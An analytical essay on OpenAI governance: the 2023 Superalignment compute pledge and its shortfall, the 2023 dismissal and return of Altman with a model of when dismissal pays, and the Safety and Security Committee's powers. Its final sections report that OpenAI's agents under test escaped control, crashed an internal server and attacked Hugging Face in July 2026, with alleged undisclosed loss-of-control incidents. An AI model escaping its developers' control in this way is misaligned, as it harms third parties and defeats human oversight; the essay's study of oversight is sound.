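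OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets out a plan to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Developers align current models partly by having people judge their answers, which won't work once the answers are too hard for people to judge. The team would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its tests could detect them. The plan implied that the team would need most of its compute late, once the automated researcher worked.

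Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team with Ilya Sutskever, who was then chief scientist and a director of the nonprofit.

### What the promise covered

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the page announcing its Superalignment team. In the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the compute was for the new team. Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for what it called "superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute". Under this later wording, any team working on the problem could use the compute.

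The words "secured to date" make a much bigger difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and that its capacity over the next four years was 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units. A fifth of the compute secured at the time of the pledge is 20 units. A fifth of each year's capacity adds up to 800 units, forty times as much.

| Illustration, in units of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
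|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| A fifth of the original chips, reserved for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of the secured stock, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of the secured stock, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Greg Brockman's forecast of OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 is about three times its budget for 2025, so tripling every year is less extreme than it may look. At that rate, a promise of 20 units would soon be small, and it comes to half of one per cent of the total capacity in the table. A company that gave alignment research 1 per cent of its capacity each year would have used 40 units by the end, twice what it had promised.

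"Secured" is vague too. If OpenAI had signed contracts for chips that would arrive the following year, it could count them or leave them out. With 100 units in hand and another 300 under contract, including the contracted units would raise the pledge from 20 units to 80.

Hardly anyone repeated the pledge with its qualifications. The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could easily think the promise covered everything OpenAI would buy over four years. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was right if he meant a fifth of what the company had that summer, but a researcher deciding whether to join the team would also have wanted to know how much compute it would have in 2026.

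### What the team received

The anonymous sources who told Kahn about the refused requests also said that Superalignment never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They were using the less generous version of the pledge, which counted only that fixed stock. But the shortfall doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the company had given itself four years to meet it. One source said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last schedule, managers could have refused almost every request until July 2026 and still kept the pledge.

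The research plan offers some support for the idea that most of the compute was meant to come late, since an automated alignment researcher would need the most compute after the team had built it. But OpenAI refused the team's repeated requests for more chips than its quarterly budget provided, and the team would not have kept asking if it had been content to wait.

After resigning, Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing on X that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also accused OpenAI of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products". These posts are the best evidence from a named person, but in the passages Kahn quotes, Leike gave no figure and did not mention the 20 per cent. He later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), so he was criticising a company he would soon compete with.

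Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

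The pledge looks weak in both accounts. If the five sources are right, a public promise of a fixed amount depended on one executive's standing and lost much of its force when he fell out with the chief executive. If the other source is right, even a chief scientist with a board seat could not get his team the chips he had promised it in writing.

According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) attributes the investigation to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Tech Brew's summary names nobody as the source of the figure. The reporters had internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, but Amodei's notes can't be the source because he left OpenAI in 2020, long before the team existed.

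Taken at face value, 1 to 2 per cent is a twentieth to a tenth of a 20 per cent share, and slower chips would make the real amount smaller. In the illustration, it would be 1 or 2 units in the first year, compared with 5 if the smallest version of the pledge had been spread evenly.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work, that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", and that they wanted close feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. That is an argument for different work from what OpenAI had promised the compute to, though it is a respectable view of how to do safety research, and many researchers would agree that they learn more from a real model than from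 speculation about a later one.

Managers also had an ordinary reason to say no. Altman testified in 2026 that it became clear in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, that OpenAI would need "a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using. This sworn testimony, which Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom, was about the company's needs in general. OpenAI made its pledge in the same year, so the chips it promised the team were becoming more valuable to the rest of the company at about that time.

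### From one team to the whole company

On 22 July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on AI safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes.

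Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US lawmakers in a letter on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI had been committed since July of the previous year to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post.

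The original text partly supports Altman, because it expected many teams to contribute. But it defined the purpose of the compute much more strictly. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. By August 2024 the stated purpose had changed from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety", and those existing efforts could count towards the total. In the illustration, a company that used 1 per cent of its capacity each year for content filters and pre-launch tests would deliver the 20 units without running any experiments on superintelligence.

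Altman's version was also more generous in one respect, because it no longer limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Read literally, it promised a fifth of all the company's compute to safety, which would be 800 units in the illustration. OpenAI may not have intended that. It has not published a figure for either kind of spending, so nobody outside the company can tell which promise it was trying to keep, or how far it had got.

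### What the board knew

The public record does not show whether the nonprofit's board approved the pledge, whether anyone told the directors how much of the compute the team had received, or whether the directors asked. Board minutes are private, so the lack of a public record is not evidence that the directors ignored the matter.

At least one director knew about the pledge, because Sutskever had co-written the announcement. He was also willing to take complaints about management to his fellow directors. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he collected evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty in a 52-page document. It is unclear whether the document covered his team's compute. If a board learns of a shortage only when one director decides to raise it, the board has no reporting system, even if that director runs the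 team.

Natasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board did not have "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News. She was speaking generally. She left the board in November 2023, four months after the pledge, so she was not a director during the period when most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse. Sutskever left the board too, so the new directors had no colleague who worked on the team. Rosie Campbell, who stayed at OpenAI for another year, testified that she was worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

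There appears to be no sworn testimony about the 20 per cent itself. Campbell came fairly close when OpenAI's side cross-examined her about the company's need for massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This answer suited Musk's case, but it fits less well with the Superalignment plan, which needed enormous amounts of compute to serve the mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that in May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. No court appears to have decided what OpenAI owed its alignment researchers.

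If the directors had known of the shortfall, they could have ordered managers to hand over a stated number of chips by a stated date, and to report every quarter until they had done so. They would first have had to choose an interpretation of the pledge, since managers could have answered a vague order by saying they would deliver the compute in the fourth year. A ring-fenced budget would have settled the amount and the schedule in advance.

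Nobody else had as strong a remedy. A public announcement is not normally a contract, because the public gives nothing in return. A researcher who had turned down another job for the promised compute might have had a better case, since the announcement was also a recruitment notice, but a judge would have struggled to enforce an amount that OpenAI had never defined. The senators could publicise an evasive answer, but their letter only requested information and gave them no control over the chips.

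Employees who left also had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Kwon later told the senators that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. During the team's ten months, though, the people who knew most about its compute had a financial reason to keep quiet if they left.

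OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee by the end of May 2024, just after the team closed. Directors led it, at first including Altman. Kwon cited it to the senators as a sign of the company's seriousness and said the committee was reviewing OpenAI's processes and policies. There is no public sign that the review covered the pledge.

### The teams that came later

OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment that it would reassign them to other parts of the company. At the end of 2024 it also closed AGI Readiness, Campbell's team, which had been particularly worried about a small number of companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. Research on that risk depends more on people and access to decision-makers than on chips, so a compute guarantee would have done little to protect it.

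The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close too. That date is probably a mistake, since Kahn reported the closure in May 2024 and WIRED gives the same month.

OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became the company's chief futurist and testified under that title in May. The testimony that The American Bazaar (2026) describes was about a tense staff meeting with Musk in 2018 and does not explain why his team closed. Unlike Superalignment, Mission Alignment was not a large experimental group, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats research that needs a lot of compute.

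Closing a team also doesn't have to end its work. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training a new model can study it earlier and may get their methods adopted more easily. Altman and Brockman's preference for close feedback suggests they favored this approach. But then no manager has the job of asking for alignment's share of the compute. After May 2024, the amount pledged was still roughly defined, but nobody at OpenAI could claim it for their own work.

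It is unclear who leads the work now. The safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese since July 2026, so she presumably oversees long-horizon alignment research. But OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named a successor to Sutskever and Leike, or said how many people and chips it devotes to the problem they were hired to solve.

When The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." This answer is poor evidence that nobody at OpenAI does the work. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but did not say how much compute they would get. The original pledge covered four years, ending in July 2027.

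## Can the power to dismiss a chief executive steer a research portfolio?

OpenAI's experience suggests that dismissing the chief executive is a poor remedy for neglected research, even though a board that can't rank 300 research projects can still choose who runs the company. On 17 November 2023, four months after OpenAI made its compute pledge, four of the nonprofit's six directors used their strongest power over the company's managers by dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. They also removed him from the board. Five days later he was running the company again, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

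### Five days in November

The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In a public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, nobody else in management had known of the dismissal in advance.

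Murati held the post for two days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, "together with colleagues". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to move quickly to give them the resources they needed (Fortune, 2023). That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned.

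Microsoft had prepared to absorb OpenAI's team. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* describes a message sent the day after the dismissal, in which Microsoft's president said the papers for a new subsidiary were ready to file. Absorbing the team would have cost about $25 billion, a figure the technology writer Siegler traces to OpenAI's chief operating officer, who calculated the cost of paying employees for their shares.

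Employees also had money at stake. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, mentions a pending deal for insiders to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. It is therefore hard to tell from the letter what employees thought of Altman's leadership, since they could have signed out of loyalty, to protect their savings, or because everyone around them was signing.

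Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us". *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the offer made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage. The Star reports that the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about merging with another company, and no merger followed.

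Under the settlement, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft would send a non-voting observer, and the board would commission an independent review.

Nadella also had a say in who might join the board later. According to the technology news site GeekWire, he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. But he testified that people at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He mostly suggested general business leaders, explaining, "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

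The terms OpenAI published did not cover how it would divide its compute. Altman told staff that his priorities included advancing the research plan and investing more in safety, and that "our research roadmap is clear". He also thanked three senior researchers for rejoining, including Jakub Pachocki, who later became chief scientist.

### The directors' reasons

Toner testified that there had been "no single cause" for the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors were reacting to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. The directors' discussions began after Sutskever confided his own worries to Toner. His memo to the board accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he testified that such conduct was "not conducive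 to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence.

Murati similarly testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

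The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous directors, rather than from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

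Taylor and Summers, who oversaw this review, had both joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation, says that the review did not produce a written report, so outsiders can't compare the summary with the evidence. The summary also seems to conflict with Luciano-Adams's report from the trial, which lists concerns about safety protocols among the directors' main reasons for dismissing Altman. The two accounts may be compatible, because a director could object to being misled about a safety procedure without believing that any product was dangerous.

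None of these accounts mentions the compute that OpenAI had promised to the Superalignment team. Research may have been a background factor, since rival executives often fight over resources. Fan and Nguyen also cite press reports in which a source attributed the conflict to a split between supporters of commercialisation and supporters of the nonprofit mission. But the pledge was only four months old, and most of the people who later described the team's compute shortage to Kahn said it worsened after the dismissal. The directors seem to have acted because they couldn't trust what their chief executive told them, and there is no good evidence that they were defending alignment researchers' share of compute.

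The trial did not settle whether they were right about him. The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

### When dismissal is worth its cost

A simple model shows why a board that did care about the chips might still leave the chief executive in place. Suppose that the directors know he is underfunding long-horizon alignment research. They gain from dismissing him only if

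qL > C

where

- L is the harm that the underfunding will do if he stays;
- q is the share of that harm that a successor would repair;
- C is the cost of the upheaval, including lost staff, delayed work and damaged relations with investors.

The harm done by the chief executive (L) and the harm done by dismissing them (C) must both be measured by how much they set back the mission. If C is 100 and a successor would repair half of L, dismissal is worthwhile only when L exceeds 200. If L is 150, dismissal would repair 75 but do 100 of new harm, so the board would do better to tolerate the shortfall. A chief executive who understood this could safely do up to 200 of harm.

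| Share a successor would repair | Harm needed to justify dismissal if C = 100 | If C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 125 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 200 |

These thresholds assume that the directors are certain of the harm, but directors are normally unsure whether long-horizon research is underfunded. If they think there is only an even chance that it is, and dismissal would repair nothing if it isn't, the expected benefit halves. With q at 0.5 and C at 100, the threshold rises from 200 to 400.

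The directors may also never find out about the harm. Suppose a chief executive does harm of 300, enough to justify dismissal, but the board detects such harm only one time in five. Dismissing him would bring a net gain of 50, but four out of five chief executives who do this much harm keep their jobs, so the power to dismiss is worth only 10 to the board on average.

OpenAI's directors appear to have underestimated C. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They gave important stakeholders no warning, did not carry out a full inquiry, and gave Altman no chance to respond. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

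Better preparation could therefore have reduced C. The directors could have found a permanent successor, won over some senior researchers and published specific reasons that the staff could judge for themselves. If these steps had cut C from 100 to 40, a harm of just over 80 would have justified dismissal.

But preparation could not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. The offer raised C and must also have lowered q. If nearly all the staff had followed Altman, he could have continued much the same research at a company not controlled by a nonprofit. His successor at OpenAI could have put alignment first but would have had hardly anyone to do the work.

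Dismissal is also all or nothing, unlike a budget, which a board can raise by 3 per cent. The board therefore has to wait until its complaints together justify dismissal. Suppose that underfunded research does harm of 60 and misleading the board does harm of 180. With q at 0.5, repairing the dishonesty alone would be worth 90, which is less than the harm of 100 from the dismissal itself. Repairing the underfunding as well brings the total to 120, so the board dismisses the chief executive.

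In that example, the research was the deciding factor, but nobody outside the boardroom would know it. If the board said only that the chief executive had not been candid, the heads of research would not learn which projects the directors wanted them to fund. OpenAI's actual statement was so general that even its largest investor could not work out what Altman had done.

### What a successor inherits

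Murati was a strange choice of chief executive for a board that wanted more compute for alignment. Kahn's sources named her among the executives who had turned down Superalignment's requests. The directors probably chose her because she knew the company and had shared their worries about Altman's honesty. But the team would have been unlikely to get more compute in her first weeks in charge.

Any successor would also have inherited Altman's agreements with Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. Sutskever said at the trial, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. A chief executive who moved a large part of that capacity into research with no product in view would have had to defend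 the decision to Microsoft, which was paying for it.

Shear might have been more sympathetic to alignment research. Altman himself praised his dedication to AI safety. But Shear held the job for only a few days, while the company was close to collapse, so his tenure doesn't show what an outsider could have changed.

The proposed merger with Anthropic would have gone much further, because it would have replaced OpenAI's leaders with people who already ran their own research programme. In the model, this means a higher q. It also means a higher C, since staff were already threatening to leave over the loss of two executives. A board that tries to change more of the research gives more people a reason to resist.

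Evidence from ordinary companies is mixed on how much a new chief executive changes. Comparing research budgets before and after a dismissal is unreliable, because companies tend to dismiss their leaders when business is bad and might have cut research anyway. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed executives who moved between large American companies and found that some habits, including research and development spending, moved with them. This suggests that leaders matter, but a company may hire a big spender on research because it has already decided to spend more.

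In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied chief executives who left for reasons largely unrelated to company performance, such as death or illness. Policies such as investment and borrowing then changed no more than usual. They changed much more after other departures, which suggests that boards that want a new direction choose a successor who will take it. Replacing a chief executive may therefore change little unless the directors already know what they want. The study looked at company-wide policies, so it would not show whether a successor moved computing chips between research projects while leaving the research total alone, or raised the total without giving alignment any more.

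### Choosing a whole outlook

Defenders of board control could cite this to support their view that a board doesn't need to give instructions about projects if it picks the right chief executive. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority also shows how much a board gains from a manager who shares its goals.

The threshold model is another reason to think that appointments are more useful than dismissals. When a chief executive retires, the company has to change leaders anyway. The board can choose a successor who cares about alignment without the added disruption of forcing anyone out, so even a small improvement is worthwhile.

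But chief executive vacancies are rare, and some founders stay for decades. A board that appoints someone this year is guessing how that person will rank projects several years from now, under pressure from competitors who may not exist yet. In July 2023, when Sam Altman was chief executive, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to superintelligence alignment. Directors who judged him by that commitment at the time would have had good reason to think his outlook suited them.

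The directors' outlook also matters. General business leaders may be better than their predecessors at replacing a chief executive without wrecking the company, which lowers C. But they may also be less likely to notice that an alignment team is short of chips, or to think the shortage justifies a confrontation.

### Threats and bargains

The threat of dismissal may change how managers behave without the board having to dismiss anyone. Suppose a chief executive values moving chips from alignment research to a product at 30 and keeping his job at 100, and the move would do enough harm to justify dismissing him. If the board has a 20% chance of finding out, his expected loss is 20, so he moves the chips. If the chance is 50%, his expected loss is 50, so he leaves them where they are. Giving the board better information can therefore protect the research.

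The threat of dismissal fails when the harm is below the threshold, however much the board knows. If C is 100, q is 0.5 and the harm is 150, a well-informed chief executive knows that the directors would lose more than they gained by removing him. The harm in most disputes over a few thousand chips is probably below the threshold.

Altman's return must have made the threat of dismissal less credible at OpenAI. Three of the directors who had used their power lost their seats, and he rejoined the board the following March. A future chief executive with a loyal staff and a rich partner could reasonably expect to survive as well. But Altman went through a public crisis and an outside investigation, and he can't be sure that his employees would rally to him a second time. After the review, the board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Both could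 help directors learn about a chip shortage if someone considered it worth reporting.

The threat could also strengthen the directors' position in budget negotiations. If the underfunding is doing harm of 300, they can credibly tell the chief executive to correct it or leave. But he only has to reduce the harm to 200, at which point dismissing him is no longer worth the harm it would cause and the board loses its leverage. The threat therefore limits the underfunding but doesn't secure the amount the directors would have chosen.

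A bargain has one clear advantage over dismissal because it can be specific. Directors could ask for 2,000 chips for three months, or for a vacant post to be filled by June. They would have to know what the research needs and later check that the team received it. They could also use milder threats than dismissal, such as refusing to approve a large contract until the chief executive agrees. Such bargains would normally stay private, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that boards never make them.

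### Dishonesty and disagreement

Dismissing a chief executive is a better remedy for dishonesty than for underfunding research. An honest successor can start giving the board accurate information without changing a single project or contract, so a replacement is likely to fix the problem. Directors can also judge dishonesty more easily. They don't need to understand interpretability research to notice that the chief executive has told two of them different things. OpenAI's directors believed they faced such a case, but the chief executive they dismissed was reinstated.

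A chief executive may instead tell the board that he is giving alignment research 2 per cent of the compute because he thinks products matter more. The directors then have no reason to doubt his honesty, and they can overrule him on the budget without dismissing him. They would need to consider dismissal only if he refused to comply. The dispute would then be about whether he accepts the board's authority, which directors can judge without knowing how many chips an experiment needs.

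## How far does the OpenAI Foundation reach into research decisions?

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, has several powers over the business that it can use without dismissing anyone. OpenAI created or confirmed them in October 2025 so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model. But research budgets do not appear in the published terms, and the nonprofit's power over them depends on wording that OpenAI has kept private.

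### The terms of the restructuring

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The fullest public text of the final terms is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware issued its own statement of no objection on much the same conditions.

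Under the memorandum, the nonprofit holds a special class of shares. As long as it keeps them, its board can appoint and remove the business's directors. The memorandum calls only the power to appoint "sole". Soon after the deal, Not For Private Gain, the coalition of critics, described the right to fire directors as "non-exclusive". Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director the nonprofit wants to keep, although the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

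The business also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, such as changing its mission, selling material assets or creating new shares whose holders can vote for directors. These do not include moving chips from one research team to another.

The business's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not stockholders' financial interests. This rule replaces the balancing of interests usually required of a public benefit corporation's directors, and holds the business's directors to much the same standard as the nonprofit's.

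The SSC oversees OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and a contract with the business gives it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions in this area. It can also require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The business must give the nonprofit the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

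### A release, a training run and a budget cut

Suppose that in the same month OpenAI's managers want to release a model, start a larger training run, and halve the compute of a team that studies whether models hide their goals.

| | Releasing the model | Starting the training run | Halving the team's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC's power to require mitigations | Yes, including a halt | Probably, but perhaps not a halt | Only as a condition of something else |
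| SSC's approval right | Yes | Probably | Only if the cut counts as a safety matter |
| Mission-only rule | Yes, if directors decide | Probably, if directors decide | Only if the cut counts as a safety matter and directors decide |
| Nonprofit's written approval | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The release is the simplest case, because the memorandum names it. The training run is harder, but developing a model normally includes training it, so the SSC should at least be able to review the monitoring and isolation around a run. OpenAI could argue that the committee can't forbid the run, since halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum mentions. The committee could reply that training a dangerous model in a weak test environment is an unsafe practice, and that it can refuse to approve unsafe practices. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of Astra,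 its most capable model at the time, and later that month it restarted its largest training run. It is unclear whether the SSC had a part in either decision.

How far the Foundation reaches into the alignment team's research decisions depends on what "safety and security" means. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority are both private. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to provide one.

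Both a narrow and a broad reading are plausible. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, it wrote that AI needs strong "safety, security, alignment and governance", which lists alignment separately from safety. In the same announcement, Christiano said that alignment was still a difficult technical problem and that this made the SSC's responsibility more important. An announcement is weak evidence of what a contract means, but this one suggests that people inside the Foundation may use these words differently.

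Even on the broad reading, the SSC might not be able to prevent the cut. Its remit covers "processes and practices". If OpenAI had a written rule reserving a tenth of its research compute for alignment, abolishing the rule would look like a change of practice that the committee had to approve. But refusing a series of requests for compute would not change any rule, so the committee would have nothing to approve.

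The mission-only rule is similarly limited because it binds directors but not research managers. If the cut did come to a board vote, the directors would be in the same position as a nonprofit's directors. They could not justify the cut by citing investors' returns, but they could still justify it by arguing that products fund later research.

The SSC could also help the team less directly. Before approving the model's release, it could require OpenAI to find out whether the model hides its goals and to give the team enough chips to do so. This would work for a six-week study of that model. It would be much harder to justify for research that might produce a useful method in 2032, because that research would not reduce the risk of this release.

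The duty to supply the nonprofit with resources may be more useful for long-horizon work. The nonprofit could ask for 2,000 chips for three months and for several of the business's alignment researchers to use them. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's chips, the computing would cost between about $7 million and $13 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so it would have difficulty arguing that the request was unreasonable, and the nonprofit's board would make the final decision. The memorandum doesn't mention chips, but the resources it lists are only examples.

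Nothing public suggests that the nonprofit has tried this. It would have to want a research programme of its own, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit is "not a research organization".

### The delays that the committee requested

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave at the same trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said that nobody at the company had resisted.

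Kolter was under oath and had direct knowledge, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the committee as a formality. But his testimony also helped OpenAI's defence. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not identify the models or the reasons, and his statement would be true of a two-day delay as well as a two-month one. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked them to give up very much.

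Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, which fits Kolter's account. Neither source gives an example of the committee asking for more alignment research or objecting when a team lost compute.

The committee's questions probably do affect research, because someone has to run the tests that answer them, which gives managers a reason to hire evaluators and reserve chips for evaluation. This could help or hurt long-horizon work. A new evaluation team might develop methods that other researchers can use. But if OpenAI gave the job to existing alignment researchers, and they spent three weeks on it before every launch, with six launches a year, they would each lose 18 weeks, more than a third of their time.

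### What the SSC knew about the escaped agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the models behind it, including one it had not released. The SSC could not have prevented the attack by halting a release. It would have needed to intervene in how OpenAI trained and tested models, where its authority is less certain.

It would also have needed to know about the problem. Besides the agents' messages in May and the responders' advice in late June, Not For Private Gain lists a later warning, on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The attack followed within days, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

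Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. Either the committee's information rights failed, or it was told and its members may have missed the significance of the messages, as OpenAI's own staff did. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but that doesn't show what the committee knew beforehand.

Kolter can attend all meetings of the business's board and receives whatever information its directors receive, including anything on safety and security. The memorandum may still leave a gap, because this access doesn't entitle him to information that managers haven't shared with the board. The committee can use its general authority to ask for more, but only if someone on it knows what to ask.

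On 16 November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the business over the attack (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If these figures are right, OpenAI had not told the public about more than 50 incidents, and the SSC may or may not have known about them.

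OpenAI disputes the way the state presents these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI company has found. The case may not reveal what the SSC knew. The state's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and the introduction to its complaint treats the nonprofit and the business as one "OpenAI", so a judge could rule for the state without deciding which of them failed.

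In response to the attack, OpenAI promised to invest "significantly more" in safety work that would let it intervene faster when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That promise does not cover research with a distant payoff.

### Nine directors on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend that board's meetings as nonvoting observers.

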